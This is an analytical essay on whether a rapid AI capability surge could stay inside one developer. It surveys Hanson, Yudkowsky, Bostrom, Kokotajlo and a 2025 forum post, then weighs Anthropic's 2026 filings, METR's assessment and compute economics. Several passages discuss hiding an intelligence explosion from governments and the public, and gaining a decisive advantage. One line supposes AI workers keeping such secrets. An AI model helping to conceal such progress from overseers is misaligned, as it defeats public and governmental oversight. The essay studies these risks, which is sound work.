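# Could a rapid AI capability surge stay confined to one company?

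## What it would mean for a surge to stay inside one company

A capability surge is a period in which one developer's AI systems improve much faster than the field's usual pace. Some surges would have ordinary causes, such as a very large new data centre. Researchers worry most about an intelligence explosion, often called recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one. If one company entered a surge first, its private models could pull far ahead of anything its rivals or the public had. Whether that lead could last depends partly on how companies build AI models and what they do with them before outsiders see them.

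### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes two stages of training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text, and engineers track its progress by its loss, a measure of how well it compresses the information in that text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to the good attempts. This is how it learns to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant. A training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), whose coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

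Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model without training it. Algorithmic insights are the know-how for training and running models, held in code, documents and people's heads. Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that a company uses to train, test and run its models. Weights can leave a company over a network, and insights can leave in an employee's memory. Compute can't leave in either way, so a rival that wants more has to buy chips and find the power to run them.

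Internal deployment is a company's use of a model it built, whether or not it ever releases the model. Companies use new models this way before selling them, for periods that have varied a great deal. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for about six months before its launch, while outside testers got GPT-5 three weeks before release. Three weeks is a minimum, since OpenAI may have tested GPT-5 on its own for longer. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April and gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

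Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, cites two older cases in its report on internal deployment, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). According to an Anthropic employee, the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI finished its Voice Engine in late 2022 and made it available in early 2024.

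Stix and colleagues count a system as internally deployed only if the developer keeps it exclusively for itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that restriction because a company may give wide autonomy to a model that it also sells, and because outsiders have the same interest in how the company controls that model. The broader definition is more useful here, since a surge could run on a model that anyone can buy if the company knows how to use it better than its customers do.

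### How a surge could feed itself

AI systems already do much of the work of building AI. At Anthropic, their share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at research and development add to a company's effective workforce, which then produces better AI systems. This workforce could become very large, because a company can run many copies of one model. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

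This loop runs through software. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes it alongside two others, one in which AI improves chip design and one in which AI helps manufacture more chips. Both of those depend on factories and take years. In a software-only intelligence explosion, better algorithms drive progress on a roughly fixed stock of chips, and each improved system can join the research almost at once. This version matters most for secrecy because a company that can surge on the chips it already has doesn't need to place unusual orders that others might notice.

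The loop could also die out. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further gain takes more work. Economists measure the balance between effort and gains with r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency, the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, the pace holds steady, and below 1 it slows. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research. Those values would mean acceleration, by one calculation to ten times the initial pace within about a year and a half,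 but the estimates rest on little data and a simplified model.

Compute is the more serious obstacle for a software-only surge. Research takes both thinking and experiments, and experiments run on chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask how far thinking can substitute for experiments. If the two are complements, like bakers and ovens, a million extra AI researchers would soon be waiting for the same chips. If more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, the loop can continue. Chan and colleagues conclude, on the limited evidence, that a software-only explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and that nobody yet knows whether they must. Long training runs could also slow a surge, although a company can keep improving a model after its main training. Chan and colleagues think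 that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

Companies hold much of the data that could settle these points, and they have reasons to keep it private. In 2025 Stix and colleagues argued that automating AI research would change those incentives. An AI system that can replace AI researchers automates a developer's scarcest labour, so it may be worth more in internal use than on sale, and selling it would give rivals the same tool. A leading company might therefore release less, and an intelligence explosion could then go undetected and concentrate power among a few people. Stix and colleagues proposed that companies share key facts about their internal systems with cleared staff and government agencies, possibly in exchange for energy and better security.

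They acknowledged that they had few cases to go on. Company practice since then has been mixed. GPT-5 seems to have spent less time in house than GPT-4, while Mythos Preview was not on general sale in its first months. Researchers lean towards Apollo's expectation but don't all share it. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear answer. Half of them expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant described a middle course, in which a company keeps its large model internal and sells cheaper ones trained on the large model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

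### News, models and the ability to match

Confinement has three senses, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

Outsiders might not know that a surge is happening. Public tests measure what a released model can do, but not how much AI is speeding up work on the next one, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) explains. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But Delaney and colleagues note that the companies have wide discretion over what goes into the reports, and a developer could probably comply without revealing how fast it is progressing.

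Outsiders might know about the surge but have no access to the models, either as customers or through a copy of the weights. They might also lack the insights or compute to match them. The lag is how long a follower needs to reach what the leader could do at an earlier date, and a three-year lag is very different from a three-month one.

News of a surge can spread while the models and methods behind it stay inside the company, as happened in the autumn of 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. On 5 November it published its conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported the finding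 to a general audience the same day. Under the terms of access, Anthropic could remove anything confidential from the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to hold back information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Rivals could learn from the published assessment that Anthropic had sped up, but it did not give them the unreleased models or the methods behind them.

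The reverse could also happen. Hackers might secretly copy a model's weights while the public still knows nothing about it, and they might run the model for months without learning how to train its successor. Rivals might also catch up without a leak by finding the same methods themselves.

### Why the question is live

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since "roughly this summer", mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He said this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. He gave no figure in that statement, and Anthropic was then preparing to sell its shares to the public.

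Within the week, Anthropic published figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Chan and colleagues date the earlier figure to March. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 kinds of task. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind, and a separate Claude model graded each one on a scale from Epoch AI, a research group, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below the top, meaning that AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude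 at least collaborated in over 90% of the work Anthropic measured, but had reached full autonomy in none of it.

The 26% estimate has several limitations. Anthropic's own models did the grading, and they may share the blind spots of the system they judged. Written records probably miss some of the work that matters most, such as a senior researcher's hunch about what to try next. A threshold can also exaggerate a change, because if many tasks were just short of "leads" in the spring, a modest improvement in Claude would have moved many of them past it at once. Most importantly, the estimate measures who does the work and does not directly measure speed. A company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and go only a little faster if the remaining tasks limit its overall speed.

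METR's study is the better evidence on speed. METR estimates that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years to October 2025. Faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, according to Globaia's summary of the findings. The doubling is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It also applies to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have sped up less.

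When outsiders learn of a surge matters as much as its size. In mid-August, Anthropic said in a public risk report, covered in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR used a different measure, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other. But METR had read the public report, a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration at the time. For at least some weeks, people inside Anthropic knew more about a possible surge than the public report conveyed, and outsiders learned the rest largely because the company chose to give METR access.

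A company that wanted to keep a surge to itself would have to hold out against several forces.

- Frontier development takes enormous sums of money, chips and electric power, and a company that has to go out and ask for more gives lenders and suppliers a reason to look closely.
- Cloud providers, chip makers and large shareholders may see a developer's unreleased work long before the public does.
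- A model earns most when customers can use it, so the wish to sell pulls the best work out of the building.
- Rivals follow quickly, sometimes by distillation and sometimes with methods of their own.
- Employees talk, and those who leave take their knowledge to the next employer.
- Signs of a surge would give foreign intelligence services a strong motive to steal the weights or the insights behind them.
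- Developers also lose secrets through ordinary break-ins and their own mistakes.

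## The dispute over one project against the world, from 2008 to 2025

Long before any company could have produced a surge, researchers were arguing about whether it would stay in one place. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question for weeks on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" was their slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

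Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that its effects would be almost without precedent. They disagreed about how likely a single AI was to go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

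Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company finds a set of tools that improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself and uses them to make its toolmakers more productive. It reveals itself only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and the team broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well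 as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed the factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leaks narrow the gap because others copy the leader, and shared standards make leaked information easier to use. Trade narrows it too, since a company that buys parts from others passes some of its gains to its suppliers. He thought information had become much leakier over history, and that this was the main reason farming and industry spread their benefits more widely than earlier transitions. In an older essay he had complained that futurists keep imagining self-sufficient colonies and factories. Small isolated groups do get more capable over time, he wrote, but groups that trade with everyone else remain far ahead of them.

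Hanson expected the first human-level AI to be an emulation, a software copy of a human brain. He found it hard to see how the leading project could get much more than a year ahead, because news of even a very expensive success would attract enormous investment to the race. He also expected the leader to start selling once its product cost much less than human wages. Selling might cause more leaks, but he thought the revenue would be irresistible.

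### Why Yudkowsky expected them to stay put

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools fed back too weakly into the work of improving them. A better text editor saves typing, but the person using it still has to think of the arguments. If a tool accounts for 5% of its makers' performance, making it 50% better makes them only 2.5% better, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If it accounts for half, the same improvement makes them 25% better, and the process has a much better chance of continuing. An AI that does AI research would have a far stronger effect than any editor, because improving the AI would improve the researcher.

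The same reasoning limits how much a company can gain from secrecy. If a company produces only 1% of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, a private 50% improvement in its own work speeds it up by half a percent. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody would pull far ahead of the world while progress still depended on thousands or millions of engineers elsewhere, but he expected AI to gradually take over that outside work until the company no longer needed it. His argument therefore depends on the share of a company's progress that it makes for itself, which researchers could in principle measure. Anthropic's 26% estimate does not measure this share, because it does not show how much the company still takes from everyone else.

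Yudkowsky also doubted that other projects could use the improvements one AI made to itself. AI programs in 2008 had little in common, and nobody sold learned knowledge that a developer could plug into a new system. An improvement that an AI made to its own code would work in few other AIs. He argued that AIs clever enough to translate improvements for one another would already understand AI theory, and that the intelligence explosion would have begun by then. Hanson replied that new technologies usually appear in a wide variety of styles and then converge on a standard, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share.

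Events have favoured Hanson on this point. The leading developers now train broadly similar models in broadly similar ways, and distillation can transfer ability from one company's model to another's. But Yudkowsky's point about feedback has become stronger, because AI systems now write most of the code at some of the companies that build them. Hanson had brain emulations in mind, and he summed up Yudkowsky's AI as a cheap machine in a basement that nobody had noticed, so neither man was describing a company like today's frontier developers.

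In the 2011 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky came closer to agreeing on what divided them. Yudkowsky said Hanson's view required intelligence to come in many small pieces, developed in many places, so that no single group did more than a small fraction of the total work. Hanson said the issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights about thinking were, and argued that most of the value of past innovations had come from small ones. Two years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky wrote that the key issue was returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more capable an AI becomes by using its abilities to improve itself. The quantity r that economists now estimate for software research is a narrower version of this idea.

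Hanson and Yudkowsky touched on secrecy only briefly. Yudkowsky had written that his argument did not need the explosion to happen within a week, and that two years would do. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered, without giving an example, that "keeping security for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

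### Bostrom and the frontrunner's lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". His answer depended on how the length of the takeoff, meaning the climb from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, compared with the time separating the leader from the runner-up.

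If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months will finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably be taking off at once. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible. Yudkowsky had given an extreme example of the same point in 2008. If software minds ran ten thousand times faster than human ones, a group fifty minutes ahead of its rivals would have gained about a year of thinking.

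To judge how large the gap might be, Bostrom looked at past technology races between states, in which the runner-up usually arrived within months or a few years. The atomic bomb was among the slower cases, with the Soviet Union taking four years to follow the United States despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project. Such races are only a rough guide to AI. A bomb test or a satellite launch is hard to hide, so the follower knows that it is behind, which may not be true of AI. The Soviet Union also had a fixed goal, the bomb of 1945, whereas a company in a surge would keep improving its AI while rivals worked to match its earlier systems.

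### Kokotajlo's argument for a slow takeoff

Many people concluded that one project could win only if the takeoff was very fast. Sotala (2016) had already questioned this link in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*. Kokotajlo (2019) argued against it in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected the arrival of advanced AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, with growth spread over many projects. Kokotajlo granted this premise and asked what advantage a lead would give in such a world.

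He argued that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The best navies of one decade were often helpless against the ships of the next. If everything runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years, and gaps of that size are common in technology.

The usual objection is that a single project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that it would only have to keep its own ideas private while using the ideas that others publish. It could then hold the largest stock of ideas while producing a small part of them. He thought leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as the technology, because they depend on people and institutions that would change little. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial methods at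 home, but he considered a whole economy much leakier than an AI project. He put the chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more, even in a gradual takeoff.

Christiano's reply was close to Hanson's. He argued that companies already use each other's private innovations by paying for them, so a project that refuses to sell earns less, buys less compute and falls behind competitors that sell and reinvest. A project with more computers than everyone else combined would make up so much of the world economy that it would look more like a coalition of states than a company. But Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead in this way and eventually win a war easily.

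Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested that a company could make money by selling the use of an innovation without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. This weakens Christiano's reply as it applies to confinement, because the company can earn money without giving away its method. AI companies sell most of their best models this way, from servers they control. But their customers can collect the outputs and train other models on them, which Google's users could not easily do with a search engine.

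Kokotajlo later found that he had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. When the whole field speeds up, followers need less time to rediscover what the leader keeps to itself, so a lead measured in months shrinks unless the leader produces much of the field's progress. He still guessed that doing about 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company. The correction brought him back to Yudkowsky's point that a project's private gains matter in proportion to how much of its progress it makes for itself.

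### The 2025 argument over secrecy

Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Kokotajlo were mainly interested in whether one project could become powerful enough to dominate the others, and whether outsiders would know about it was a side issue. Secrecy is the main subject of *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post is explicitly speculative and gives reasons why a company might want to conceal an intelligence explosion and might manage to do so.

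Some of the motives are commercial. Like Stix and colleagues, the author expected a company to gain more from using its research-capable models than from selling them, though it could keep selling weaker ones. A company also wants its competitors to stop racing, and an announcement might make them spend more, especially if they believe the winner will take everything.

A company may also have reasons to keep secrets for its government or from it. The country that first builds a system far beyond human ability would gain a huge strategic advantage, so its government would press for the technology to serve national security, and large military projects are secret by default. A company that did not want to join a military project would have reason to hide its progress from the government. It might also fear that public alarm about catastrophic risks or lost jobs would lead the government to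 shut it down, slow it or nationalise it. A foreign adversary that stole a model capable of automating research could close the gap quickly if it had enough chips to run it, and stricter security against theft would tend to make the company more secretive towards everyone.

The author then listed the objections.

- A company might need customers' interactions to train powerful models, which would mean serving an up-to-date model to many people.
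- Foreign intelligence agencies, particularly China's, would probably find out anyway, so governments would gain less from running a covert project.
- The more people knew about such a large development, the more likely it would be that one of them talked.
- Data centres and their power supply are hard to hide, and satellite images already show the largest sites.
- Companies need to keep raising capital, which is easier for those that build in public.

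The author considered these objections reasonable but not decisive. Investors might fund a company they believed in, and AI workers might keep secrets better than human ones. Most of the data centres would already be built when the explosion began, and from outside they would look the same whether they were serving customers or running research. The author concluded that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". The post gives no probability, and its argument rests on incentives, with few actual cases as evidence.

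One commenter doubted the premise because they expected strong competition to reduce the value of each extra gain in intelligence, since cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones. They also thought the evidence so far was "quite positive" and pointed against secrecy, but allowed that this could change quickly. The author had conceded much of this in the post, writing that companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones.

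The author replied that progress could look smooth from inside a company and abrupt from outside. If a company's research accelerates but it keeps releasing models at the same intervals, each release will be a bigger jump than the last. The company could therefore build up a considerable lead without hiding anything.

The commenter's evidence has weakened since then, because in 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale and withheld details of its speedup that could have helped rivals. But Anthropic let METR publish news of the speedup, so the post's argument may hold better for models and methods than for news.

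Each of these arguments depends on how fast a surge runs compared with how fast its results spread. In Hanson's scenario the leader is about a year ahead and its rivals have time to respond, while in Yudkowsky's the leader finishes before they can. Most of the ways a surge could spread move at a human pace. A company takes months to hire a rival's engineer and use what that person knows, and a training run can take three months or more. At the field's ordinary speed, such delays set a well-informed follower back only a little. If the leader were moving ten times faster, a rival that learned everything on the first day and then spent three months training a model would finish about two and a half years of ordinary progress behind.

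## Anthropic's accounts in 2026: could a surge run on money, chips and power already in hand?

Christiano had objected to Kokotajlo that a company that refuses to sell its best work earns less, buys less compute and falls behind. How soon that would hurt the company depends on how much money, chips and power it already has. For years outsiders could only guess at Anthropic's position, because it was private and did not publish full accounts. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 2 November, with results up to the end of September.

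Anthropic also warned investors in the amendment that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October version as putting self-improvement at the core of the business plan, because Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it.

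### Cash, revenue and the compute bill

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company attributed the loss mainly to the price of compute it had rented at short notice, and also to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without those charges and stock-based pay, it made a profit of about $2.5 billion. The net loss was $23.3 billion, of which $21.9 billion was a non-cash loss from revaluing notes and similar instruments as the company's own value rose.

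Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the quarter, or 58% of revenue, up from 48%. According to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026), about half of that went to short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long ones. Staff cost $1.7 billion, of which $1.1 billion was stock.

Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and could borrow another $14.8 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Its share sale then raised $81 billion, from 980 million shares at $83 each (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Some of that money went to existing shareholders, who were selling 23.6 million shares when the offering was smaller (Anthropic, 2026, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*).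 If that number stayed the same, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees, which would bring its cash and short-term investments to roughly $211 billion.

### Why the commitment totals differ

Anthropic owns little of the hardware it runs on. It spent just $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. It gets its compute through contracts with cloud providers, chip lessors and data centre developers, and press reports give very different totals for these contracts. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, used the October version, which left the overall total blank. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the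 later figure from the amendment.

| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) | Sean |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud contracts, including those with SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimated $125–150 billion of compute for 2028–2031 | Forlini |
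| $630 billion | Seven service and equipment contracts, 70% of them non-cancellable by value | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts plus chip leases | Kahn |
| Roughly $800 billion | One analyst's overall reading of the October filing | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including leases that have not started | EconoTimes |

The smallest figure covers only the minimum that Anthropic must pay three suppliers even if it leaves the capacity idle. Microsoft's contract lets Anthropic cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. The $567 billion figure includes an estimate for 2028–2031 that Anthropic keeps out of its official total, so it is not simply a part of the $895 billion figure. By November Anthropic's estimate for all such arrangements had reached $150–175 billion, which brings firm and estimated spending together to more than $1 trillion.

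Forlini also dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which cannot be right, because Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) gives year-end figures of $54.6 billion for purchase commitments and $50.2 billion for leases that had not begun. Anthropic must have signed most of its contracts during 2026. According to the same newsletter, the October measures overlap, so the $832 billion sum of its three main layers, which is close to Mowshowitz's rough total, may count some contracts twice.

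About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion belongs to arrangements that Anthropic can end or that depend on unmet conditions. The payments run to 2045, so the important numbers for a surge lasting a year or two are the $69.8 billion due in the 12 months from October 2026 and the $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030.

### How long could Anthropic pay without its customers?

If Anthropic had stopped selling everything on 1 October 2026, the $211 billion in hand would have paid for 64 months of compute at the third-quarter rate of $3.3 billion a month. But payments under its contracts rise to about $5.8 billion a month in the first year. If the rest of the payments due by 2030 fall evenly, they come to about $9.7 billion a month after that. On this schedule the money would cover about 27 months of compute.

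The company would also have to pay its staff and other running costs. These costs were about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, or $1.5 billion a month, excluding compute, stock pay and the donation charges. They shorten the runway to 23 months, or to about 16 without the proceeds of the share sale.

A company in a surge would more likely withhold its best models and keep selling older ones than stop all sales. Anthropic does not publish revenue by model, but if it kept half of its third-quarter revenue, the money would last about 31 months. All these estimates leave out the credit line, since lenders might not lend to a company that had just given up most of its income. They also assume that payments jump after the first year, and the money would last longer if payments rose gradually.

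Chan and colleagues cited a calculation in which progress reaches ten times its initial pace in about a year and a half. A surge that fast could finish before Anthropic ran out of money, even if it had no customers. A slower one would force it to resume selling to customers or to raise money from investors, who would ask about the lost revenue.

Its suppliers could cause trouble sooner. Anthropic reserves buildings early and puts off the larger spending on chips, so some of that space still needs hardware. Part of that hardware depends on other companies' credit. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are funding a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027, and Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults. Lenders agreed to these terms when Anthropic's revenue was growing twelvefold in a year, and they might refuse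 similar terms if it stopped selling.

The 2025 forum post on secret intelligence explosions made a rough guess at the cost of one by extrapolating from training costs. This gave a range of $70 million to $2 trillion, which is too wide to rule out much. The post used $10–100 billion as its main scenario because that was near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. For comparison, a year of compute at Anthropic's third-quarter rate costs about $39 billion, and the contracts for the next year come to nearly twice that.

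The post suggested several ways to pay.

- A government that was convinced could fund the project, though it would then want to know more about it.
- Private investors might back it on trust. The author compared the sums with the Channel Tunnel, at about $21 billion in today's money, and the Gorgon gas project in Australia, at $54 billion.
- The company could go on selling weaker models, which cost less to run and need less security.
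- It could give limited access to a few customers who earn a great deal from each hour of expert thinking, such as quantitative trading firms, or compete with those firms itself.

The largest private raise by an AI company cited in the post was OpenAI's $40 billion in March 2025. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single private round in May 2026 and then sold shares to the public for more. Investors gave it this money because of its strong sales, and much of it was still unspent when the company said a surge might be near. A developer in that position has already solved the fundraising problem the post described, at least for a couple of years.

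### What would move from customers to research

Stopping sales would free only a minority of Anthropic's chips. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, while serving customers cost $2.4 billion. Customers therefore accounted for at most about 27% of compute spending, unless Anthropic books some of their use, such as free accounts, under another heading. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing in the same period, but that exceeds total compute spending, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs.

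*AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic had projected it would spend more than twice as much this year on training its models as on running them for users. As a rough check, this also puts customers' share at less than a third of the two costs combined.

If Anthropic moved all of that capacity to research, its researchers would have about 37% more compute. Withholding only the best models would free less compute. Parekh reports that a trade newsletter projects Anthropic's capacity will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027. At that rate, about six months of ordinary growth would add as much research compute as giving up every customer. Giving up those customers would also be expensive, since they paid $16.3 billion in half a year for a service that cost $2.4 billion to provide.

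Anthropic could still probably switch the freed chips to research without much trouble, since its software already spreads work over four families of chips. Chips that serve customers can also run copies of Claude as researchers. But a single gain of 37% is small beside the tenfold speedups in the explosion scenarios. Speedups that large would have to come from getting far more research out of each chip.

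### Can thinking stand in for experiments?

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to researchers when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. A value near zero means the company needs the two in fixed proportions, like the bakers and ovens earlier. A value well above 1 means plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

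A standard formula for research output is R = (aLᵖ + (1 − a)Cᵖ)^(1/p), where L is research labour, C is the compute available for experiments, a is the weight on labour, and p = 1 − 1/σ. (When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ.) Suppose labour and compute have equal weight, and a company uses AI to multiply its research labour while keeping the same chips. Research then speeds up as follows.

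| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Most it could ever reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | No limit |

With σ at 0.5, a million AI researchers could do little more than double the pace of research, and progress would soon slow again because ideas get harder to find. With σ at 2, each improvement in AI adds labour that speeds up research almost in proportion, and this feedback loop can continue if returns to research effort are high enough. The outcome is less clear for values in between. At 0.8, a company could have a large surge that then levels off.

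Equal weights probably overstate labour's share. In the third quarter, Anthropic's entire staff, including non-researchers, cost $1.7 billion, while compute not used to serve customers cost about $7 billion if the first-half split still held. That gives labour a weight of less than a fifth. With a weight of one fifth, the ceiling falls from 2 times to 1.25 times when σ is 0.5, and from 16 times to 2.4 times when σ is 0.8. The calculation is crude because some of that compute already runs Claude as a researcher and should count as labour.

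Forethought, a research group in Oxford, made the best-known case that compute would not stop an intelligence explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argued from past gains in software efficiency that returns to research could well be high enough for AI-driven software progress to sustain itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) addressed the objection that economy-wide estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital mostly fall below 1, which would limit AI research to a modest speedup.

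Davidson doubted that these estimates carry over to a company with thousands of times more researchers, because they come from ordinary changes in the mix of workers and machines. Abundant researchers could pick better experiments, run them on smaller models, stop failures early and make fewer coding mistakes. Davidson also noted that frontier training runs had grown faster than companies' total research compute, so companies could run fewer full-scale experiments, yet algorithms had kept improving. He thought limited compute was more likely to slow an explosion in its later stages than to prevent one. In a later paper that year, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden put the chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%.

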